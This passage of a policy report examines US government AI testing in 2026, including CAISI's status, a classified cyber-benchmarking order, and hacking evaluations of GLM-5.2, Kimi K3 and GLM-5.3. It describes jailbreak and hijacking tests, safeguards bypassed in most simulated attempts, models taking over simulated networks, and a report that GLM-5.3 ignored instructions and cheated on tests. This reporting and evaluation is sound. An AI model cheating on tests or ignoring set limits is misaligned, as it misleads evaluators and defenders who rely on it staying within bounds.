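Mythos had also set off a dispute about who should do the testing. The model found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Security officials argued that intelligence agencies should examine any model with such abilities before release. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office headed by Sean Cairncross, proposed a large testing center under the Director of National Intelligence.

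Commerce officials replied that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if spies ran the tests, and that other countries would regard the testing as a weapon. The first concern doesn't apply to Chinese developers, who weren't cooperating anyway, but the second may apply even more to their models. If the NSA announced that a Chinese model was dangerous, a buyer in Brazil or Indonesia would have good reason to question the motive and couldn't check the result. The buyer would find it harder to dismiss a report from a standards agency that names its benchmarks.

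The Commerce Department seemed to be ahead on May 5, when CAISI announced its new agreements with American developers and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Days later the announcement disappeared from NIST's website. The Next Web reported that CAISI's staff were told to take it down but not why. On May 21, Trump called off signing an executive order that would have given CAISI a formal mandate, saying he worried it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The order he signed 12 days later didn't mention CAISI.

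### The executive order of June 2

Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, have 60 days to create "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". They must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Trump ruled out any compulsory license.

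The most natural reading of the order is that the NSA director decides which models are covered and all three agencies decide what to share. The agencies are to share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", and the next sentence leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director, in consultation with others. That phrase most naturally refers to the threshold for coverage, the only thing the agencies have to determine in the earlier sentence. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, later wrote that the order lets the NSA director decide when to share the assessments. He may turn out to be right in practice, because the Treasury is unlikely to release hacking results over the NSA's objections.

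Whoever decides, developers and researchers are the only recipients named. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points out that the agencies don't have to give Congress an unclassified summary, that Congress's auditors have no role, and that freedom of information requests won't produce the criteria or the results.

Trump's order doesn't mention China either, but it doesn't limit the benchmarking to American models. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that companies can't opt out of the NSA's part in the system. Developers of Chinese open-weight models couldn't prevent testing in any case, since the NSA can download the models like anyone else. The agency may well have been testing them before the order, and it would have no reason to announce this.

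A classified lag would measure something narrower than CAISI's eight-month figure, because the order covers hacking but not mathematics, science or general software engineering. Hacking was one of V4 Pro's worst subjects, so a hacking-only lag for that model would probably have been longer than eight months. For GLM-5.2, the next Chinese model CAISI assessed, the hacking lag was shorter than the overall lag. Two officials could therefore correctly quote different figures for the same model, one public and one secret.

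The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), mistakenly called the order the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation" of frontier models. CAISI had announced four weeks earlier that it was already evaluating unreleased models. The error is understandable because CAISI had published very little about that work and its announcement was no longer online.

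It's hard to judge how good the new process is. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that cuts to federal agencies undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Bessent and Cairncross, whom The Wall Street Journal had described as the winners, were soon at odds, with Cairncross thinking the Treasury had become too involved and Bessent thinking Cairncross wasn't acting urgently enough. The White House finished its framework for testing models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House still hadn't published it.

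### The reported order to stop publishing

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's report of June 9. Unnamed sources said administration officials, including Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the executive order. At the time, concern was growing that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The sources expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the executive order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

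The White House neither confirmed nor denied this. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort, with numerous agencies contributing to its success". Huston gave the same answer when Axios asked about CAISI's absence from the executive order, and a Commerce spokesperson declined to comment (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026).

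On June 26, Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Budd praised the NSA's expertise and didn't object to its new role. He asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside the other agencies and, "to the extent possible", publish. His main example was the testing of Chinese models. He cited the DeepSeek reports of September 2025 and May 2026, and argued that such findings help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms.

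There seems to have been no public reply to Budd. On August 13, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to explain by September 1 why CAISI had been unable to publish its assessments (Khanna, 2026). In November, the White House still wasn't answering the Associated Press's specific questions about the unit.

CAISI also lacked a permanent director who could argue for publication. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. His successor, Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary.

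### Did the order cover Chinese models?

The order may cover reviews of DeepSeek, but the published accounts don't make this clear. Gizmodo describes the order as covering CAISI's "AI model reviews", and Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, refers to "leading AI models".

Chinese models were apparently exempt from the reported order, or soon became so. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, less than six weeks after the Journal's report, and NIST's list of CAISI's publications also includes later assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The Associated Press's statement in November that the unit "has stopped publishing its research" was therefore too broad.

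The release dates alone don't show that there was a pause. Eleven weeks passed between the reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, compared with earlier gaps of ten and 20 weeks between CAISI's reports on Chinese models. CAISI completed the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 8 and released it nine days later (CAISI, 2026). The White House may have had to approve the 21-page report, or the nine days may have been the normal time needed to publish it.

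An exemption for Chinese models would make sense, because the reported worry was about models like Mythos, and a report on a Chinese open-weight model doesn't expose an American company's secrets. But CAISI published hardly any other kind of model report. The last full report on an American model in NIST's list is the one on o1, from December 2024. If officials exempted Chinese models from the start, the order stopped very little, unless CAISI was about to publish on Mythos or another American system. The alternative is that the order covered everything and officials relented within weeks, possibly because GLM-5.2 had become so famous. Budd evidently believed in June that the reports on Chinese models were at risk.

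### Secret questions and secret scores

Much of the case for secrecy applies to the test questions rather than the scores. A hacking test written by the NSA might use unpatched software flaws that the agency knows about, and publishing the test would reveal those flaws to attackers. But testers can publish the scores while keeping the questions secret, as with PortBench.

Scores can be sensitive too. If the government announces that a free model is unusually good at breaking into hospital networks, criminals learn which model to download. A rival may also learn from a score what the Americans have missed. If CAISI reports that a Chinese model is poor at hacking while Chinese military hackers are using it with great success, those hackers will know that the American tests don't capture what they are doing.

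For open-weight models, though, criminals can find out almost as much by trying the model themselves, so a published score saves them a little time at most. A small bank or a rural hospital gains more from the warning because it can't test every new model. Publishing results for unreleased American models carries more risk, because attackers can't try those models themselves and a company might stop handing them over if the results were unflattering.

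The criticism of the eight-month figure best shows what publication achieves. Brand and Lambert traced the figure to three benchmarks within two weeks because CAISI had published the scores for all nine. Specialists with security clearances could do the same for a classified figure, but there are fewer of them, and many work for agencies with a stake in the answer. Companies also need to see results to act on them. The 2025 hijacking tests, for example, would not have helped a business about to give DeepSeek access to its email if the NSA had kept the results classified.

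Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a compromise in which officials would keep their benchmarks classified but publish the abilities or amount of computing that trigger a review. Export controls on computer hardware already work this way, with public limits on things like processor speed. Publishing the thresholds would let developers know whether to expect a review, but it wouldn't reveal how a particular Chinese model had scored.

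Secrecy also puts American companies at a commercial disadvantage. In a letter of August 4, released by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), senators warned against subjecting American models to "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" while Chinese ones look cheaper, easier to get and more predictable. A foreign company may care more about whether the US government will let it keep using a model it has bought than about which model is eight months ahead.

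### What officials get to see

GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, a week after the Journal's report. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that within days the model had "rocked the internet" by matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working as an agent. Sacks had said that month that the American lead was only six to nine months, and Stanford's AI Index suggested that the lead had largely disappeared. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought it quite possible that China had much better models in private.

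The government published no figure for the new model until July 17, when CAISI reported that it was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, an American model from the previous December. That was less alarming than a comparison with Opus 4.8, which was newer. Secrecy didn't cause most of the delay, since CAISI finished its tests only on July 8. But if the result had stayed secret, officials without access would have had only what people were saying about the model online. Officials with access might have been less alarmed, but they couldn't have told others why.

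A classified test result is also hard to dispute. An adviser who wants tighter limits on chip sales can tell the president that secret tests show China catching up, and colleagues without the right clearance can't check which benchmarks were used. Only intelligence work could settle Stamos's worry about unreleased Chinese models, so some information will have to be secret, but that doesn't justify hiding test results for models that anyone can download.

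Releasing only some of the results could mislead people more than releasing none. Suppose CAISI tests five Chinese models and finds lags of 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9 months, an average of 6. If officials publish only the lags of six months or more, the average will appear to be 7.3 months. If an agency that wants a bigger budget leaks only those of six months or less, it will appear to be 4.7. Every published number would be correct, so outsiders couldn't discover the problem by repeating the tests. Once they suspected that results were being released selectively, they might stop believing the reassuring ones even when these were representative.

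There isn't much evidence that officials have filtered the Chinese results in America's favor. Two of CAISI's findings about GLM-5.2 would not have helped Lutnick promote American AI. CAISI said the model was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, and found it potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese models it had tested.

Khanna complained about a different omission, writing that CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, the one subject on which the Action Plan explicitly asked for published evaluations. CAISI's main findings on GLM-5.2 do not mention it. Khanna called this a refusal to publish, but CAISI may instead have stopped running the test. Either way, the omission does little to make the United States look good, since propaganda was among the easiest findings to use against Chinese models.

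CAISI has published detailed accounts of what Chinese models will help an attacker do, but almost nothing from its more than 40 evaluations under agreements with American developers. Officials who rely on the public reports therefore see American models mainly as the stronger models in comparisons with Chinese ones. The American developers' own reports fill only part of the gap. Transformer noticed that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI, but none found by CAISI.

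## July to September 2026: tests of hacking ability in GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

CAISI reported on three more Chinese models between July and September 2026, and its focus shifted to hacking. Its July report on GLM-5.2 rated hacking ability and general ability on separate scales. Its next two assessments, of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, covered only hacking, so GLM-5.2 is the most recent Chinese model whose general ability level CAISI has published.

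### Why the testers turned to hacking

In April 2026, two American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, suddenly became much better at hacking. UK AISI wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that their gains were among the largest it had observed since it began such tests in 2023.

Both models are closed, so if criminals misuse them, the developers can ban accounts, add filters or withdraw the models. A developer can do none of this once it has published a model's weights. UK AISI therefore treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. The White House had done the same in its Action Plan a year earlier, but the ability it was worried about did not appear until April.

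Nine days after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers were worried about advanced hacking becoming much cheaper. GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as its American rivals, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Hacking tests also had a technical advantage by this time, because they still had plenty of room at the top, unlike CAISI's mathematics contests.

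### An exploit test and a simulated company

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how well a model can write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws in other software. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the official fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can.

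The benchmark has 16 milestones, from making the program crash to taking control of it, and a model's score is the percentage of milestones it reaches across all the flaws. A model can therefore score 30% by making partial progress on many exploits without completing any.

The test doesn't show whether a model can find unknown flaws, because the fix shows where to look. But real attackers often have the same help, when a company has published a fix that many customers haven't installed yet. The test also covers only one program, V8, and a model that does poorly on it might do better against software that fewer experts have checked.

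"The Last Ones" tests whether a model can sustain a long attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody defends the network, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers ensured that at least one route through exists. A real intruder can't count on these advantages, so a success shows only that a model could take over a small and badly protected network.

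### GLM-5.2

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public. By mid-July it had a market value of $65 billion, although its 2025 revenue was $105 million.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released on June 16. It rated the model on par with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in general ability, and with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in hacking. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged by about six months in general ability and about four months in hacking.

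CAISI included Mythos Preview in the comparison, though Anthropic had given that model only to selected organizations. These were the scores, in percent:

| Domain | Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | ExploitBench | 21.4 | no result | 38.1 | 57.2 |
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 32 (partly imputed) | 48.4 | 65.6 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
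| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 95.0 |

GLM-5.2 was 36 points behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and 38 behind on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs. On GPQA-Diamond and in mathematics, GLM-5.2 was within about two points of it, and scored higher on one contest. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy, by about half as much on ExploitBench and PortBench.

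Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but said it did significantly worse on PortBench than even Opus 4.6, which had scored 60% in May. Z.ai published no hacking results of its own.

Opus 4.6 had scored 46% on CTF-Archive-Diamond in May, about seven points more than GLM-5.2, so "similar to Opus 4.6" slightly overstates GLM-5.2's performance on that test. But CAISI's hacking scale also includes ExploitBench and two older benchmarks, and British testers found the two models similar on a different set of tasks.

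The capability tests were also fairer to the Chinese model than one might expect. CAISI took a prompt for the mathematics tests from Z.ai's own instructions, and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. The prompt only specifies how to lay out the answer, but its effect was larger than any of the mathematics gaps in the table. For the American models, CAISI turned off external filters so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores.

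### Did the lag shrink by two months?

In May, CAISI had put V4 Pro about eight months behind. GLM-5.2 came out less than two months after V4 Pro and was about six months behind, which makes it look as if China had narrowed the gap by two months in that time.

The scores in the table don't fit this very well. Outside hacking, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were never much more than two points apart, which is within the margins of error, and V4 Pro was ahead on two of the seven benchmarks. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, from August 2025, and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which is four months newer.

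GLM-5.2's better hacking explains part of the difference, but CAISI had also changed the tests. It used 16 benchmarks in May and 15 in July, and the July results leave out abstract reasoning, the domain in which V4 Pro had been 33 points behind GPT-5.5. CAISI gives no reason for this in its appendix on method. The number of models stayed at 35 even though GLM-5.2 was new, so CAISI must also have dropped at least one older model.

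In May, CAISI gave every domain equal weight. The July appendix doesn't mention weights, but if the rule still applied, each of the four remaining domains counted for a quarter of the total. ExploitBench, CTF-Archive and PortBench would then make up 37.5%, counting only the benchmarks in the table. In May, the three benchmarks with large gaps made up half. A Chinese model with the same strengths and weaknesses as V4 Pro could therefore have looked closer to the frontier in July than in May.

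The rest of the method was much the same as in May. CAISI began its trend lines with OpenAI's o1 and drew a 95% confidence band around each. It calculated the hacking scale separately, so a model's mathematics scores can't affect its hacking score.

GLM-5.2 may well have narrowed the gap a little, but the two figures come from different sets of tests and differ too little to show how much China gained.

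### Refusals that depend on the wording

CAISI put 30 plainly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, and the model refused most of them. It still refused most when testers reworded the requests with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreak also often made its answers less detailed. This was a big improvement on DeepSeek's R1-0528, which complied with 94% of malicious requests in 2025, though the two tests were different.

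Then CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, and the model refused none of them, probably because they look like ordinary security work. Companies pay people to write exploits for their own software to see how serious a flaw is, and the same work is useful to criminals. Refusing only users who admit criminal intent would therefore stop few criminals.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive questions about biology more often, and in more detail, than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so this result doesn't show how much the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

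The hijacking results were better. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked, so CAISI used software that keeps trying new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not for as long as the American closed ones. This part of the test covered only one type of attack, with five runs per model. It is still useful to businesses, because the owner of an agent has good reason to leave its protection against hijacking in place.

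### The British estimate of the hacking lag

In July, UK AISI gave its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. It compared the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with American closed models on two kinds of tests.

The shorter tests covered particular skills, such as finding flaws in websites or working out what a program does without its source code. UK AISI used 70 tasks, which it sorted by the experience a person would need:

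| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Technical background but little security experience | 18 |
| About one to three years of experience | 25 |
| Three to ten years | 19 |
| More than ten years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts per task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. That is much better than one would expect from its 32% in CAISI's hacking test, and it suggests that the lag depends on the choice of tasks even within hacking.

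The longer tests were simulated networks, including The Last Ones. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then got stuck. UK AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

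UK AISI summed this up as a lag of four to seven months for "recent open models". That range fits GLM-5.2, which lagged by four months on the short tasks and seven on the network. But V4 Pro must have lagged by more than seven months on the network, because it did worse than a seven-month-old model that was itself behind the frontier. The range therefore fits the summer's best open-weight model better than it fits open-weight models in general.

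For models released between January and September 2025, UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests. It concluded that the gap had since narrowed. Its evidence is better than a comparison of CAISI's May and July figures, because it used only 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare new models with old ones. But it published few details of the 2025 tests, and its ranges for 2025 and 2026 overlap. It also thought that its setup slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it hadn't tried to maximise their performance. Correcting for this would shorten the 2026 lag a little, and perhaps the 2025 lag too.

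UK AISI warned that the result didn't predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the American models from February, before those jumps.

The models differed much more in cost than in skill. One full-length attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

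### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised to publish the weights by July 27. American and British testers didn't wait. On July 23 they published a joint evaluation, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated in August. They found Kimi K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but significantly worse than the newest American models:

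| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | significantly higher |
| ExploitBench flaws exploited to the highest level | no figure | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

At the highest level, an exploit lets the attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never got that far, so its 32% on ExploitBench was all for partial progress. That score wasn't far behind those of some models on general sale, such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which CAISI had scored at 38% and 41% earlier that month. The count of complete exploits shows the difference much better than the percentage, because an exploit that stops short of control may be of little use to an attacker. With only 41 flaws, a true success rate of up to about 7% could still have produced no successes by chance.

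Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps on the simulated network in one of ten attempts and reached about step 15 on average in the other nine. Only four publicly released models, all closed, had completed the network before, and the most reliable had done so in six or seven attempts out of ten. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network without human help, once someone had told it to and given it access.

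With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). On a real network, though, each failure would give the defenders another chance to notice the attack.

Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack during the tests. The American models again ran without their external filters, so the results compare the models' capabilities. The public version of a leading American model would have refused the same requests more often.

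The evaluation was preliminary and did not measure Kimi K3's general ability, which other people were debating at the time. The testers ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. Moonshot hadn't yet published the weights, so CAISI couldn't download the model as it had done with V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's position on the chart of hacking ability over time therefore comes from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' positions come from several benchmarks. This makes its confidence interval wider, and the testers gave no lag in months.

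GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score was 21.4% in the July 8 report and 24% in the joint evaluation two weeks later, and neither document explains the change. The earlier score had a margin of ±0.9 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The testers may have repeated the runs or changed the software around the model. CAISI had written its own version of the benchmark for the first report, with a limit of 300 messages per task, and such details can easily change a score by two or three points. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is eight points when both scores come from the joint evaluation, but almost 11 when GLM-5.2's score comes from the July 8 report.

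### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, two months after GLM-5.2. This time the company itself warned that its model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners evaluated the model during that time. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

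A warning like this also promotes the model, so Z.ai's figures needed checking. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the company claimed 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. That score would put GLM-5.3 behind Mythos 5, but it was more than twice what CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2 and close to the 57.2% it had measured for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so most of the gain must have come from additional training rather than a larger model.

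CAISI published its own assessment on September 17. It ranked GLM-5.3 above earlier open-weight models in hacking, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported from Anthropic. That agrees with the direction of Z.ai's claim, though a model could be the best open-weight hacker while scoring far below 54.4%. Tests by other groups give a better idea of the size of the gain:

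| Who ran the test | What they measured | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | ExploitBench | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Z.ai | ExploitGym, another exploit benchmark | 130 tasks | Mythos 5: 247 tasks |
| Z.ai | CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws | 84.5% | |
| Anthropic | Working exploits in 410 attempts | 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Ability to develop exploits | more than twice GLM-5.2's | |
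| Irregular, a security research firm | Multi-stage attacks completed at least once | 3 of 13 | |

The Japanese result comes from a government institute that doesn't sell AI models. It published its findings on October 30, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Doubling CAISI's two scores for GLM-5.2 gives 43 to 48%, so Z.ai's 54.4% is at least believable.

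*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports Anthropic's count, which puts the Chinese model nearly level with Mythos Preview. The difference between 50 and 56 successes could easily be due to chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers see free models as dangerous. But it also gains from appearing far ahead of its competitors, and these figures show an open-weight model catching up with one that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release generally.

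If that's right, the lag behind Mythos Preview in writing exploits was about four months, from April to August. In July the forecaster scaling01 predicted that Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview until March 2027. That forecast was about general ability, and both may be right, since a developer can train a model for one skill without improving its other skills as much. For a hospital or a power company, the date when Chinese models catch up at hacking matters more. By the time GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5, which was well ahead of GLM-5.3 by Z.ai's own figures.

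Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. This is hard to reconcile with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests even after a jailbreak. GLM-5.3 may refuse less often than GLM-5.2, or Anthropic's techniques may have been better than the public ones CAISI used. Either way, the two weeks spent strengthening GLM-5.3's safeguards didn't achieve much.

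Irregular's tests were closer to a real attack because the model had to complete several stages. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This standard is lenient because a model that succeeds once in many attempts gets the same credit as one that always succeeds. GLM-5.3 also still trailed the leading models.

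In separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored its instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, says the model cheated. Cheating can inflate a benchmark score, as it may have done for GPT-5 in 2025. Z.ai's scores would be more convincing if someone had read the transcripts and counted the cases of cheating. Ignoring instructions is also a problem for defenders who want to test their own networks with GLM-5.3, because they need an agent that stays within the limits they set.

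By October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. It is only slight evidence against the most alarming predictions, because investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used, especially if it ran on the attacker's own computers, and companies often take months to discover a break-in.

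## July to November 2026: how officials and Congress used the results

Congress had wanted these tests and paid for them. In May 2025, 11 days before the AI Safety Institute became CAISI, the leaders of the House select committee on China, Republican chairman John Moolenaar and then-senior Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, asked Lutnick to expand the institute's work on Chinese AI. They cited a "strong national security need" to understand and predict China's progress, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role* (2025). The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026) reported that lawmakers allocated $10 million to NIST for fiscal year 2026 and told it to evaluate Chinese frontier models and estimate how far behind they were.

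In July 2026, a government test found Kimi K3 well behind American models in hacking, a week after the model's announcement frightened investors. In November, Moolenaar and another committee chairman cited a different CAISI finding to argue that China was dangerously close behind.

### A week of alarm over Kimi K3

*Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reports that when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on Thursday, July 16, it said the model performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5 and "substantially outperformed" Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis, however, ranked Kimi K3 above Opus 4.8 but below Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). On Saturday, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap between the US and China had closed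 to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

By then, share prices had already fallen. Gordon and *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026) give these changes for Friday, July 17:

| Share or index | Change |
|---|---|
| Z.ai, Chinese AI developer | almost −30% |
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | −9% |
| TSMC, Taiwanese chipmaker | −7% |
| South Korean and Taiwanese indexes | more than −6% |
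| Japanese index | −4% |
| Nvidia, US chip designer | −1.2% by 2 p.m. in New York |
| Nasdaq 100, US technology index | −1.0% by 2 p.m. in New York |

Chip shares had been falling before the announcement, so Kimi K3 wasn't responsible for all of the losses. The biggest loser in the table was a Chinese competitor of Moonshot, and American shares fell less than Asian ones, so the pattern isn't simply one of China beating America. On Monday, shares in China's largest chipmaker rose by as much as 5.4%, according to *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026). The same article quotes an analyst who said that valuation estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic had dropped by $314 billion.

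Investors seem to have been asking who would still make money from AI, and who would still need so many chips, if a model this good was this cheap. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of output and Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5. (DeepSeek charged $3.48 for V4 Pro, so Kimi K3 was cheap only by American standards.)

On July 21, before any government had published a result, Lango (2026) argued in *Wall Street Misread Kimi K3* that the investors were wrong. Lango pointed out that Moonshot had promptly run short of chips, and argued that cheaper models might increase demand for chips.

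### What a hacking test could settle

CAISI and UK AISI published their joint test on July 23. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write exploits for Chrome, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the best American models averaged 76.2%. Shen (2026) wrote in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the result challenged "Washington's brewing anxiety" over Chinese open models.

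The result does count against Fedasiuk's "matter of weeks", at least in hacking. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on April 23, had scored 41% on the same benchmark, so American models had passed Kimi K3's level at least 12 weeks before Moonshot announced it. But Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had rated about equal to Opus 4.6, a model from February. These findings suggest a lag of roughly three to five months in hacking, although the testers didn't calculate one.

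The test couldn't show whether Moonshot had exaggerated, because the company had advertised Kimi K3 for long coding projects, office work and complex reasoning. A model could match Fable 5 at designing a website and still be much worse at breaking into a browser. The testers also didn't study prices or the demand for chips, the things investors cared about.

Even the hacking result wasn't entirely reassuring. Kimi K3 had taken over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and four days later Moonshot published the model's weights. Someone who protects a small hospital from hackers may not be much reassured that America has models that are better at hacking.

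The testers published a week after Kimi K3 was announced, whereas CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 had come a month after that model's release. In June, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, had proposed a 72-hour limit on the Commerce Department's risk assessments of advanced Chinese systems. Kimi K3 was announced on a Thursday and shares fell the next day, so even a 72-hour assessment would have come too late to calm the markets. To publish before markets react, CAISI would need the model before its release, and Chinese developers haven't offered early access.

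### How the administration responded

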